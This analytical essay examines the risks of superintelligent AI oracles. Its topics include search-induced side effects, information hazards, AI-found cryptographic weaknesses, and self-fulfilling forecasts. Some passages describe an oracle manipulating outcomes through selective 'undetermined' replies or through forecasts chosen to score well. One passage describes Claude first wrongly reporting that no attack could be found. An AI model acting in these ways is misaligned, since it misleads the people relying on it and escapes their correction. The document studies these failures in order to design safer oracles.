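A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a longer search can turn a rare danger into a likely one. Suppose that one possible plan in 100 has a disastrous side effect, and that the oracle scores each plan only on how well it cures cancer. The harmless plans' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The disastrous plans' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation. The oracle compares a number of plans and returns the one with the highest score.

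By Bayes' rule, the probability that a plan with score *x* is disastrous is

$$P(\text{disastrous} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + 99\,e^{\frac{1}{2} - x}}$$

The 99 is the number of harmless plans for every disastrous one. As the score rises, the exponential term shrinks and the probability that the plan is disastrous grows, from about 0.6 percent at a score of 0 to 11 percent at 3 and 48 percent at 5. Searching through more plans raises the highest score the oracle is likely to find.

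| Plans compared | Typical best score | Chance that the best plan is disastrous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | about 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | about 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | about 47% |

The share of plans that are disastrous is the same in every row, and only the number of plans the oracle compares changes. A panel that somehow knew that 1 percent of all plans were disastrous might estimate a 1 percent chance that the oracle's chosen plan is disastrous. If the oracle compares a million plans, that estimate is too low by a factor of 47. To do better, the panel would need to know how many plans the oracle compares, which the panel cannot find out from the question.

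The result depends entirely on the assumed link between score and harm. If disastrous plans scored the same as the others on average, the chance of disaster would stay at 1 percent however many plans the oracle compared. If they scored one standard deviation worse, comparing more plans would make disaster less likely, and with 1,000 plans the chance would be well below 0.1 percent.

It is hard to say which assumption is closest to the truth for a real question. High-scoring plans may be more likely to cause harm because ignoring side effects leaves more options. Anything that damages tumors can go into the plan, whatever else it damages. But many disastrous plans are also bad at their stated aim. A drug that kills patients within a week will score badly if the score counts years of healthy life. A harm mentioned in the question will also count against a plan, but the person asking can only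 mention harms they have thought of.

The risk also depends on how the oracle chooses among high-scoring plans. Instead of returning the best plan, it could return a random one from the top tenth, a design researchers call a quantilizer. In the toy model, the chance of disaster would then be about 4 percent, even if the oracle compared a million plans. Choosing from the top hundredth would raise it to about 9 percent. The answer would be weaker than the best plan, which might be a serious drawback if only the very best plans would cure cancer.

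### Whether language models have solved the problem

Present-day language models don't respond to requests for help as the Outcome Pump does. The January 2025 LessWrong post *is hidden complexity of wishes problem solved* points out that they can answer "How do I save grandma from a burning house?" without proposing anything bizarre. The post presents this as possible evidence of progress, but not as proof that the problem is solved, since nobody at the time had a robot that could carry out the rescue as safely as a human firefighter.

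This is evidence against the idea that any machine will take a request in an absurdly literal way. But a language model learns from human writing, so its plans tend to resemble those that people would suggest. In the toy model, asking it for a plan is more like drawing one from those people have already thought of than like finding the best of a million. A superintelligent oracle would be most useful for problems that such plans have failed to solve. If its operators make it generate and compare huge numbers of new plans, the effect of the search may return, even if each part of the system gives sensible answers when asked directly.

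In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay explaining that it was about how complicated human values are, and so about how much a machine's goals would have to include. He objected to readers who took it as a prediction that AI would fail to understand those values. An oracle might be able to describe in detail why people would hate a plan, and still return it because it scored best on the question they asked.

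Another proposal is to build a machine that avoids large side effects in general, so that nobody has to list the unwanted ones. Arbital's *Low impact* gives the example of a machine that has to paint all cars pink without releasing tiny self-copying robots that keep copying themselves after the last car is painted. The difficulty is measuring impact. *Low impact* reported that no known formula plausibly captured the intuitive meaning. A cure for cancer would have an enormous impact even if everything went well, because millions of people would live longer. A crude measure that compared the size of the population with and without the plan might favor curing cancer and then killing as many people as the cure had saved.

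### Evidence that wording is a poor guide to content

Chatbot developers have faced a simpler version of the panel's problem. For years, they trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse based on the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested judging the answer instead.

"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" begins with two prompts about igniting a material commonly used in fireworks. Both ask for the same information, but the first sounds like an engineering exercise, while the second is blunter and sounds slightly more suspicious. o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the first in full and refused the second. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with the paper's new method, declined to give the specific details even for the first prompt, and referred the user to safety standards and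 manufacturers' instructions.

Anyone who judged these prompts by how they sounded would have made the same mistake as o3. The content of the answer depended on the information requested, which was the same in both prompts. Two prompts prove little, though, and an attentive human reviewer might have noticed that they were equivalent.

The new method, which Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training, gives the model a reward for each answer during training:

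$$r = h \times s$$

Here *h* is the answer's helpfulness and *s* is its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies them, an answer that clearly violates the safety policy earns nothing, however helpful it is. A polite refusal that suggests a safe alternative might have a helpfulness of 0.5 and a safety of 1, and would earn 0.5. The model therefore learns to help as much as it can without breaking the policy. The user's wording still matters somewhat, because the policy requires the model to refuse even harmless general information if the user states a clear intention to do harm.

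The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, two-thirds of them about illicit activities. They compared two pairs of models, and each model answered every prompt four times. The models in the matched pair were meant to differ only in the kind of safety training they received. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, was a more realistic comparison, but the two also differed in design, training data and general ability.

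Another AI model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, without seeing the answers. Benign prompts were clearly harmless, malicious ones stated or strongly implied a harmful purpose, and dual-use ones could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. The same model marked each answer as safe or unsafe and scored the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. The table compares the models given safe-completion training with those trained to refuse.

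| Prompts | Matched pair: safety | Matched pair: helpfulness | Production pair: safety | Production pair: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Higher |

The matched pair is the better test of the method, and in that pair safety improved only on dual-use prompts. We would expect this if wording were a poor guide to content, because dual-use prompts are the ones where it is hardest to tell from the wording what the user wants. But the pair compares two ways of training a model, and safe-completion training also rewards partial answers, so the gain doesn't measure how often wording would mislead a reviewer.

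Any classifier of intent would surely label the cancer question benign. But all four models also gave some unsafe answers to benign prompts, so even with present-day chatbots, a clearly harmless request does not guarantee a harmless answer.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's. Human reviewers also compared the matched models' answers to 2,000 of the original prompts, with three to five people judging each comparison. They rated 90 percent of the answers from the model with safe-completion training as safe, against 87 percent for its counterpart. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

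Other researchers have also moved toward judging answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that treats safety as a property of a model's output, after findings that refusal training can be shallow and brittle. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a plain-language summary of the study, points out that an easy way to make a model safe is to have it refuse everything. A panel could also refuse every question, but then there would be no reason to have an oracle.

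These results favor reviewing answers over reviewing questions, at least for known hazards. The study's main graders checked whether an answer broke a written policy, which covers things like step-by-step instructions for wrongdoing and the disclosure of sensitive data. A superhuman plan for curing cancer could have a disastrous side effect without resembling anything in the policy. The human reviewers and the model that graded severity did not see the policy, so they could have objected to other kinds of harm. But they were reading answers about familiar dangers such as weapons, hacking and fraud, and they still had to recognize the harm from the text.

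## True answers that are dangerous to know

An oracle's answer may be dangerous even if it has none of the faults described so far. It can be true, give people what they asked for, and cause no side effects for anyone who uses it as intended, but knowing it may also let people do something harmful. A panel that wants to prevent such answers has to judge from the question alone whether answering it might reveal a dangerous truth, and how dangerous that truth would be.

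### Information hazards

Bostrom's 2011 paper divides information hazards into several types. Specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, are data hazards, while a general idea that a trained person could develop alone is an idea hazard. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to copy it, since they then know the effort can succeed.

Leaving out details works well against data hazards. GPT-5 did this when it declined to give specifics about igniting a fireworks material. Omitting details works less well against an idea hazard, because the general outline is the dangerous part. If someone asks whether an amateur could make a certain poison from household chemicals, even the answer "yes" tells them it is possible, so restricting an oracle to one-word replies would not remove the hazard.

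Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which arise when someone points out which of many known facts would be useful to an attacker. This is a problem for one of the 2012 proposals, that operators publish their questions in advance so that outsiders can object. Outsiders would also learn from the questions which weak points the operators thought worth asking about.

### Why useful and dangerous truths may lie close together

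If the physicist Michael Nielsen is right, a panel could not avoid most information hazards by rejecting questions on a few recognizable subjects, such as weapons design. "Deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use," he writes in *ASI existential risk* (2025), an essay on artificial superintelligence. His main example is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology and materials science, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen argues that people could not have had those benefits without the dangers.

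Nielsen expects the same of machines. People will want systems that seek truths without restriction, because useful truths are so valuable, and these systems will inevitably uncover dangerous truths closely related to the useful ones. Developers can add guardrails, but somebody has to decide which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and Nielsen doubts that armies, companies and open-source programmers will agree. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a much simpler goal to build towards. Guardrails are also cheap to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents.

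The history of quantum mechanics is better evidence about whole fields than about single answers. The theory contains no bomb design, and the first bombs required years of engineering and a lot of scarce uranium and plutonium. An oracle could explain why silicon conducts electricity without mentioning either metal. A panel that approves only narrow questions would therefore get some protection, although many harmless answers may be dangerous in combination. The protection is weakest for questions that ask for a deep new theory of how something works, and these are the questions that make a superintelligence most attractive.

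### Recipes for ruin

How dangerous a true answer could be depends on what there is to discover. The worst case would be what Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls a "recipe for ruin". This is a simple, inexpensive set of instructions that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Examples would be instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb or an easy method for starting a deadly pandemic. Nobody knows of such a recipe today.

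Nuclear weapons do not qualify either, because they are too hard to make. But Nielsen uses them to explain why the absence of known recipes isn't very reassuring. Described without the physics, the Hiroshima bomb consisted of two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry, that had to come together in the right way. Anyone who had never heard of nuclear weapons would think it obvious that this could not destroy a city. Only someone who knows a lot about relativity, particle physics and the exponential growth of chain reactions would find it plausible.

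Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, called the atomic bomb project a great folly and predicted, "as an expert in explosives", that the bomb would fail to explode. He had taught science at the US Naval Academy, and Nielsen thinks it unfair to remember him as unimaginative. But the explosives he knew released chemical rather than nuclear energy. A review panel could likewise consist of real experts whose expertise is only in the previous generation of weapons.

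The question that led to the atomic bomb also looked harmless. In 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were studying what happens when neutrons strike uranium, and their results led to the discovery of nuclear fission. Most panels would have approved their question as pure science. The physicist Leo Szilard might have hesitated, because he had thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years earlier, but few panels would have included someone with his foresight.

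Recipes for ruin may not exist, or may be so rare that nobody ever finds one. The bomb is a single dramatic example, and most surprising discoveries in physics have not given anyone the power to destroy a city. Nielsen acknowledges that thoughtful people disagree with him, including the programmer John Carmack, who refuses to consider the question. Nielsen suspects that the disagreement comes from training, and that economists, for example, have less sense than physicists or chemists of what may remain undiscovered in the physical world. That may explain why people disagree, but it doesn't show who is right, since physicists could just as easily have generalized too much from the bomb.

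Nielsen believes that someone will probably discover a recipe for ruin if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would bring the discovery much closer. He admits that he does not argue for this in detail and agrees that people may reasonably ask him to, since Szilard and Einstein approached President Roosevelt with specific claims about which materials would undergo fission and why.

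He gives three reasons why a similar case is hard to make for superintelligence. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it doesn't require superintelligence. Sensible people hesitate to develop or publish such routes. And a convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the catastrophe. These are fair explanations for the lack of a detailed argument, but they would apply equally well if no such routes existed, so they leave the probability that such routes exist roughly unchanged.

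Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on circumstances, not just the laws of nature. As Nielsen points out, a pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is immune, and long-range missiles would be less dangerous if somebody had built an effective missile shield first. A true answer that would be catastrophic in one decade could therefore be harmless in the next.

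Dangerous knowledge can also come from research outside weapons programs. Nielsen mentions researchers who accidentally made a mousepox virus deadlier, and scientists who were pursuing mirror bacteria out of curiosity. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognize them, and several of the scientists trying to create them have publicly abandoned the work.

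### The attacks on HAWK and AES

A panel would have to worry about dangers much smaller than the ruin of humanity, and there are now good measurements of one of them, cryptanalysis, which is the search for ways to break the codes that protect messages, bank accounts and software. Researchers can measure an attack's strength by how much work it takes, and compare it with the best attack that people had found before.

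On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two results from its AI model Claude Mythos Preview in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The first was an attack on HAWK, a method for producing the digital signatures that computers use to check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard meant to remain secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

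Claude found, developed and checked its attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and mostly helped manage the project. Several copies of Claude worked together. One rejected the central idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work.

For the smallest key size, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. If each step took a billionth of a second, the earlier attack would take about 585 years and the new one less than five minutes. HAWK's designers meant this size as a challenge for attackers, and larger keys remain impractical to break. But they would need to be twice as long to provide the security the designers intended, which removes much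 of HAWK's appeal.

The second attack was on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001 and which is one of the most closely studied encryption methods. The version Claude studied scrambles a message in ten rounds, but researchers often test weakened versions with fewer. Claude made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the running time. This work also cost about $100,000. The attack does not threaten the full cipher, and it is impractical even against the weakened one, because the attacker would first have to get the defender to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, a number with 32 digits.

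At first Claude would not seriously attempt the problem. It insisted that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and explained one failed search by saying "there's nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its working instructions to look for new ideas. It found the central idea over the next three days, with only three more substantive messages from people, mostly instructions to keep to the target and aim for something worth publishing.

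Claude first reported that there was nothing to find, then found a publishable attack on the same target because its operators pushed harder. It had therefore been wrong about whether it could find one. This also makes *P(a | q)*, the probability of a particular answer given the question, harder to estimate, because a panel that read only "Can you improve the best attack on seven-round AES?" would not know how hard the operators intended to push.

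Claude discovered the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. Part of the delay came from having to learn much of the cryptography as they went, and specialists might have been quicker. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because it runs from start to finish on a computer, so anyone can see whether it recovers the key. Reviewers who waited for the answer before judging it would have spent weeks unsure whether the AES attack was real or a mistake.

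### What a reviewer could have foreseen

Anyone who read the question "Is there a faster way to recover a HAWK key?" could see that a working method would help people forge signatures. Anthropic called both July attacks "expected results", because the standards competition exists to expose weak candidates and because researchers had been improving attacks on weakened AES for years.

Earlier in the same standards effort, researchers had shown that several candidates were insecure, including SIKE, which they broke in an hour on a laptop. From that record, reviewers could have concluded that some of the remaining candidates would probably fail too. But they could not have told from the question whether HAWK would be one of them, and the two years of expert review would have been a reason to think it wouldn't.

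The strength of the attack was just as hard to foresee. After July's two main results, Claude produced further attacks that Anthropic described as preliminary. All of them came from essentially the same request, to find a better attack than the best one known.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, smallest key size | 2<sup>64</sup> steps | 2<sup>38</sup> steps |
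| AES, 7 of 10 rounds | Wholly impractical | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2<sup>98</sup> pairs of messages | Fewer than 2<sup>30</sup> messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2<sup>70</sup> pairs of messages | Practical |
| Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 | Various | Less than 10 times better |

LEA is a cipher for small, low-power devices. Its full version, like that of AES, remains unbroken. The attack on its weakened version used to need an impossible quantity of data and now runs on an ordinary computer, while attacks on three other targets barely improved. A panel cannot learn from the table how often such questions lead to an attack, because Anthropic listed the successes but not the searches that found nothing.

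Most of the harm from improving an attack comes when some attacker first has enough computing power to run it. If an attack would take a year of computing, making it 800 times faster brings it down to eleven hours, and criminals may start to use it. The same improvement to the attack on seven-round AES changes nothing outside the research literature. A panel would have to predict whether an answer will bring an attack within someone's reach, and an error of a few powers of two in its estimate could make that prediction wrong.

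### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The July attacks, by contrast, broke nothing that people were using. The researchers had found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the companies, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

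The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. So there are no public figures to compare with July's 60 hours and $100,000, and outsiders cannot tell how much the models did by themselves.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A panel would find this case hard to judge, because the companies know that a weakness exists but will not know how much damage it would allow until somebody spends the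 money to find out.

The government's first public response came on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that three US agencies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An upgrade cannot protect messages already copied, so delay is risky even without an immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to take several years to move their own systems, now plan to do so by the first half of 2027.

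In Bostrom's terms, the companies held back the data and released the idea. They could hardly avoid releasing the idea, because people who run computer systems need a reason to hurry. But every hostile intelligence service also learned from the announcement that AI can find new weaknesses in cryptography now in use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the difficulty of warning the public without causing panic or helping adversaries.

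Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use. It was separate from a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that Anthropic had published that Monday. Whitehouse said the discovery might have been unexpected but was broadly "in the set of scenarios that we were contemplating", according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The agency had foreseen this kind of danger well enough to have a migration plan with target dates in 2031 and 2035, but it had to learn from the United States, through classified channels, that this particular weakness existed.

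### Stopping the questions

Since the danger is visible in the subject of such questions, a panel could refuse all of them. The US government has tried something similar. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times story recounted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026), the joint statement suggests that the companies are continuing their tests.

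The companies defend the research by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their announcement gives this some support, since two rival companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. If others are close to finding a weakness, rejecting the question leaves the weakness in place and defenders unaware of it. But asking when nobody else is close creates a danger that might not have arisen for years. To decide, the panel would need to know how far other researchers have got, which rivals have good reasons to keep secret.

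Refusing by subject also requires the panel to recognize the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. A request that names a cipher is easy to catch, but the HAWK attack relied on solving a problem in pure mathematics, and earlier researchers had proved that an efficient solution would make an attack possible. Someone could have asked an oracle to solve that problem without mentioning signatures, keys or HAWK. A cryptographer who had read the earlier proof would have seen the danger, but if nobody had yet proved the connection, the question would have looked like ordinary mathematics to everyone on the panel.

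## How the effects depend on what people do with the answer

Even if a panel knew the oracle's answer, it would still have to forecast what people would do with it and how much harm would result. These are the terms *P(u | a)* and *H(a,u)* in the formula for expected harm. Both depend on owners, rivals, investors and governments, most of whom will decide what to do after the panel has voted. If the answer is a forecast, their decisions can change whether it comes true.

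### Owners, rivals and governments

A company that receives a cheap method for desalinating seawater might license it to everyone, or patent it and charge as much as cities short of water will pay. The method works equally well in both cases, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading it which the company will do.

Rivals' reactions to an answer are harder to forecast than what the oracle's owners will do with it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warn in their 2012 article that an answer which gives one group a large advantage may provoke others to attack or compete. Suppose a government asks how to intercept every incoming missile, and the oracle returns a design that works. The finished shield would hurt nobody, but a nuclear-armed neighbor would know that its own missiles would be useless once the shield was ready, and might attack before then.

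Suppose the shield would save 100,000 lives on average, and an attack during its construction would kill 10 million people. If the chance of an attack is 2 percent, the expected loss is 200,000 lives and the panel should refuse the question. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected loss is 50,000 and the panel should approve it. Knowing the full design would do little to help the panel choose between those percentages.

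The neighbor might not wait for the answer. News that the question had gone to the oracle could be enough to start an arms race, which is another drawback of publishing questions in advance. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that a question affects people only through its answer.

An oracle can also influence events by declining to answer. The 2012 article points out that repeated replies of "undetermined" can steer the development of a technology. Engineers who ask whether each of ten reactor designs is safe, and get "undetermined" nine times and "yes" once, will probably build the design that got the "yes". A manipulative oracle could choose the reactor this way, and an honest one could do so by accident if that design was just the easiest to analyze. A reviewer who looked at any one of the nine "undetermined" replies would find nothing to object to.

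### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes someone who asks an oracle for the price of a stock one week from now, hoping to make easy money. Anyone who hears the answer will take it into account when trading. Their trades may make the answer wrong, even if it would have been right had nobody heard it.

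A prediction can also come true because people were told it. If a respected oracle predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and the company may go bankrupt as a result. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling. Machine learning researchers call any prediction "performative" if it alters what it predicts. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, this happens whenever a model's prediction concerns people. That seems too sweeping, since people ignore many forecasts about themselves, but it does describe most forecasts that anyone would pay for.

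Betting markets provide some recent evidence about when people respond to public forecasts. On the betting site Polymarket, the probability that Joe Biden would withdraw from the US presidential race reportedly rose from about 19 percent before the debate of 27 June 2024 to about 50 percent the next day (Nechepurenko, 2026, *Price as Focal Point*). Donors and party officials were then reacting to that number as well as to the debate. Nechepurenko does not claim that the market caused their panic, and describes the wider evidence on whether public forecasts change behavior as mixed. The effect seems to be stronger on donors and journalists than on ordinary voters, and stronger when a change in the market price lasts.

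People also don't reliably give the most weight to the most accurate forecast. Nechepurenko cites a comparison of betting platforms in the 2024 election cycle in which the most visible platform was the least accurate. An oracle with a long record of correct answers would probably have more influence than any of these platforms, so its forecasts would be more likely to change the outcomes they predict.

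### A bank run with two accurate forecasts

Let *p* be the probability that the oracle announces for some event, and let *f(p)* be the probability of the event once people have heard the announcement. The announcement is accurate if

$$p = f(p)$$

A value of *p* that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point of *f*. Suppose the question is "How likely is a run on this bank next month?" Depositors ignore any announced risk below 30 percent, but many of them hurry to withdraw their money if the figure is higher:

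$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 0.05 & \text{if } p < 0.3 \\ 0.9 & \text{if } p \geq 0.3 \end{cases}$$

| Announced probability | Probability after the announcement | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Yes |
| 20% | 5% | No |
| 50% | 90% | No |
| 90% | 90% | Yes |

An announcement of either 5 percent or 90 percent would be accurate, and any other would be wrong. An honest oracle could give either answer, but a run is 18 times as likely if it says 90 percent. The panel cannot tell from the question which answer the oracle will choose.

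*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a similar example. A founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announced 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that number would become her actual chance of success. An oracle that picks one of them is making a decision about the founder's future on grounds that were not part of her question.

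### How an oracle might choose

The choice may depend on how developers reward the oracle. A common method is to penalize it by the square of its error, counting the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the announced probability *p* is accurate, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for an announcement of 5 percent and 0.09 for 90 percent. An oracle that minimizes its penalty would therefore announce 5 percent, and the bank would probably survive.

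That is only luck, because the penalty favors whichever outcome is easier to predict, regardless of what it does to depositors. If a panic made the run 99 percent certain, the expected penalty for announcing 99 percent would be 0.0099, and the oracle would do better by causing the run. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a bank-run example in which announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would be accurate. The expected squared-error penalty is largest for 0.6 and the same for the other two, so it gives the oracle no reason to prefer a sound bank to a collapsed one.

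An oracle trained in this way may also score better by being inaccurate. Suppose that *f(p)* = 0.15 + 0.5*p*. The only accurate announcement is 0.3, with an expected penalty of 0.21. If the oracle instead announces 0, telling people that the event is impossible, the event's probability and the expected penalty both fall to 0.15. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, and errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common in their simulations.

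One remedy, from *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), is to make several predictors compete in a zero-sum game, where one can gain only what another loses. A predictor would then gain nothing by making the outcome easier to predict, because that would help its competitors just as much.

Bengio and colleagues instead train their predictor without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, separate code selects one using written criteria that people can audit, which could include preferring the forecast that leads to the least harm. For the bank, that would presumably mean announcing 5 percent. This seems better than leaving the choice to a scoring rule, but somebody has to decide what counts as harm. If the bank is hiding a fraud, for example, an early run might do less damage than a later one.

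Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report the smallest set of probabilities that remains correct whichever part of it readers decide to believe. In a worked version of the start-up example, the chance of success with no forecast is 0.4. The smallest set then lies between 0.1 and 0.4, which excludes both optimistic answers. A variant of the rule that must include every self-fulfilling answer gives a range from 0.1 to 0.9, which would tell the founder very little.

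A panel that knew the rule and the function *f* could work out the oracle's answer. But to know *f*, it would have to know how people would respond to every possible announcement, including those never made. Heitzig lists estimating these responses as an open problem, since only the announcement the oracle makes has an observable outcome.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Some questions have no accurate answer. Suppose people take precautions against an epidemic only if the announced chance of a large outbreak is at least 50 percent, and the real chance is 10 percent with precautions and 90 percent without them. Any announcement of 50 percent or more is too high, and any lower one is too low.

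In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can defeat itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied with proofs that accurate public forecasts can exist. For a single probability, an accurate forecast exists whenever *f* is continuous, because its graph starts at or above the line *f(p)* = *p* when *p* is 0 and ends at or below it when *p* is 1, so it must meet the line somewhere. The epidemic has no accurate forecast because its *f* jumps over the line.

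Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may choose at random can always find well-calibrated predictions efficiently, even if *f* jumps. In the epidemic example, the forecaster could switch at random between 49 and 50 percent. Outbreaks would follow 90 percent of the time after the lower figure and 10 percent after the higher one, or about half the time overall. Anyone who treated the two figures as practically the same would think the forecaster had an excellent record, but nobody could use the forecasts to tell when an outbreak was coming. Perdomo criticizes calibration as a standard for the same reason, and constructs cases in which perfectly calibrated predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes.

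It often works better to ask the oracle for a separate forecast for each way people might react, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends. For example, the oracle would announce a 90 percent chance of an outbreak if people take no precautions and a 10 percent chance if they do. Both figures remain correct after people hear them, because neither depends on guessing how people will react. However, the people who write the question must know which reactions matter, and depositors and investors can react in many more than two ways.

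### The counterfactual oracle

Another option is to ask what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward for accuracy only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. The operators ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
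2. The oracle produces an answer, *o*, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. A random draw then decides what happens to the answer. Usually the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and read the answer only after that.
4. Occasionally, perhaps one time in 100, the draw leads to an "erasure", and nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with *o* and pays a reward for accuracy.

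The reward is

$$R = I_E \times S(F, o)$$

Here *I<sub>E</sub>* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the real outcome, and *S* is a score that rises with accuracy, such as −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle maximizes its expected reward by answering with the expected value of *F* given an erasure.

This removes the incentive to influence readers. Suppose the oracle could write a message that would frighten investors into a crash, which would make the share price easy to predict. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads the message, and an unread message cannot frighten investors. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a diagram of causes and effects. The random draw cuts either the link from the answer to the world or the link from the world to the reward. The argument assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic system.

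The oracle also no longer chooses between self-fulfilling answers, because an answer nobody reads cannot make itself come true. But people read most of its answers and can still react badly to them. Suppose the bank's depositors are already nervous, and the chance of a run would be 35 percent if the oracle said nothing. The counterfactual oracle answers 35 percent. That is above the depositors' threshold, so the chance of a run rises to 90 percent, even though the oracle had nothing to gain from one.

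Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the resulting errors in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. Only a public prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate. With training, the network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for those that people read.

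Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since anyone who has read it knows that its premise is false. The objection matters a great deal for questions about banks and share prices, but much less for a question about next month's rainfall, which forecasts do not affect, or when a forecast's few readers cannot affect the outcome.

The design also restricts what people can ask, because the automatic system must be able to score an answer that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment after an erasure. A plan for curing cancer would be even harder to score, since scoring it would mean carrying it out, and the answer would then affect the world.

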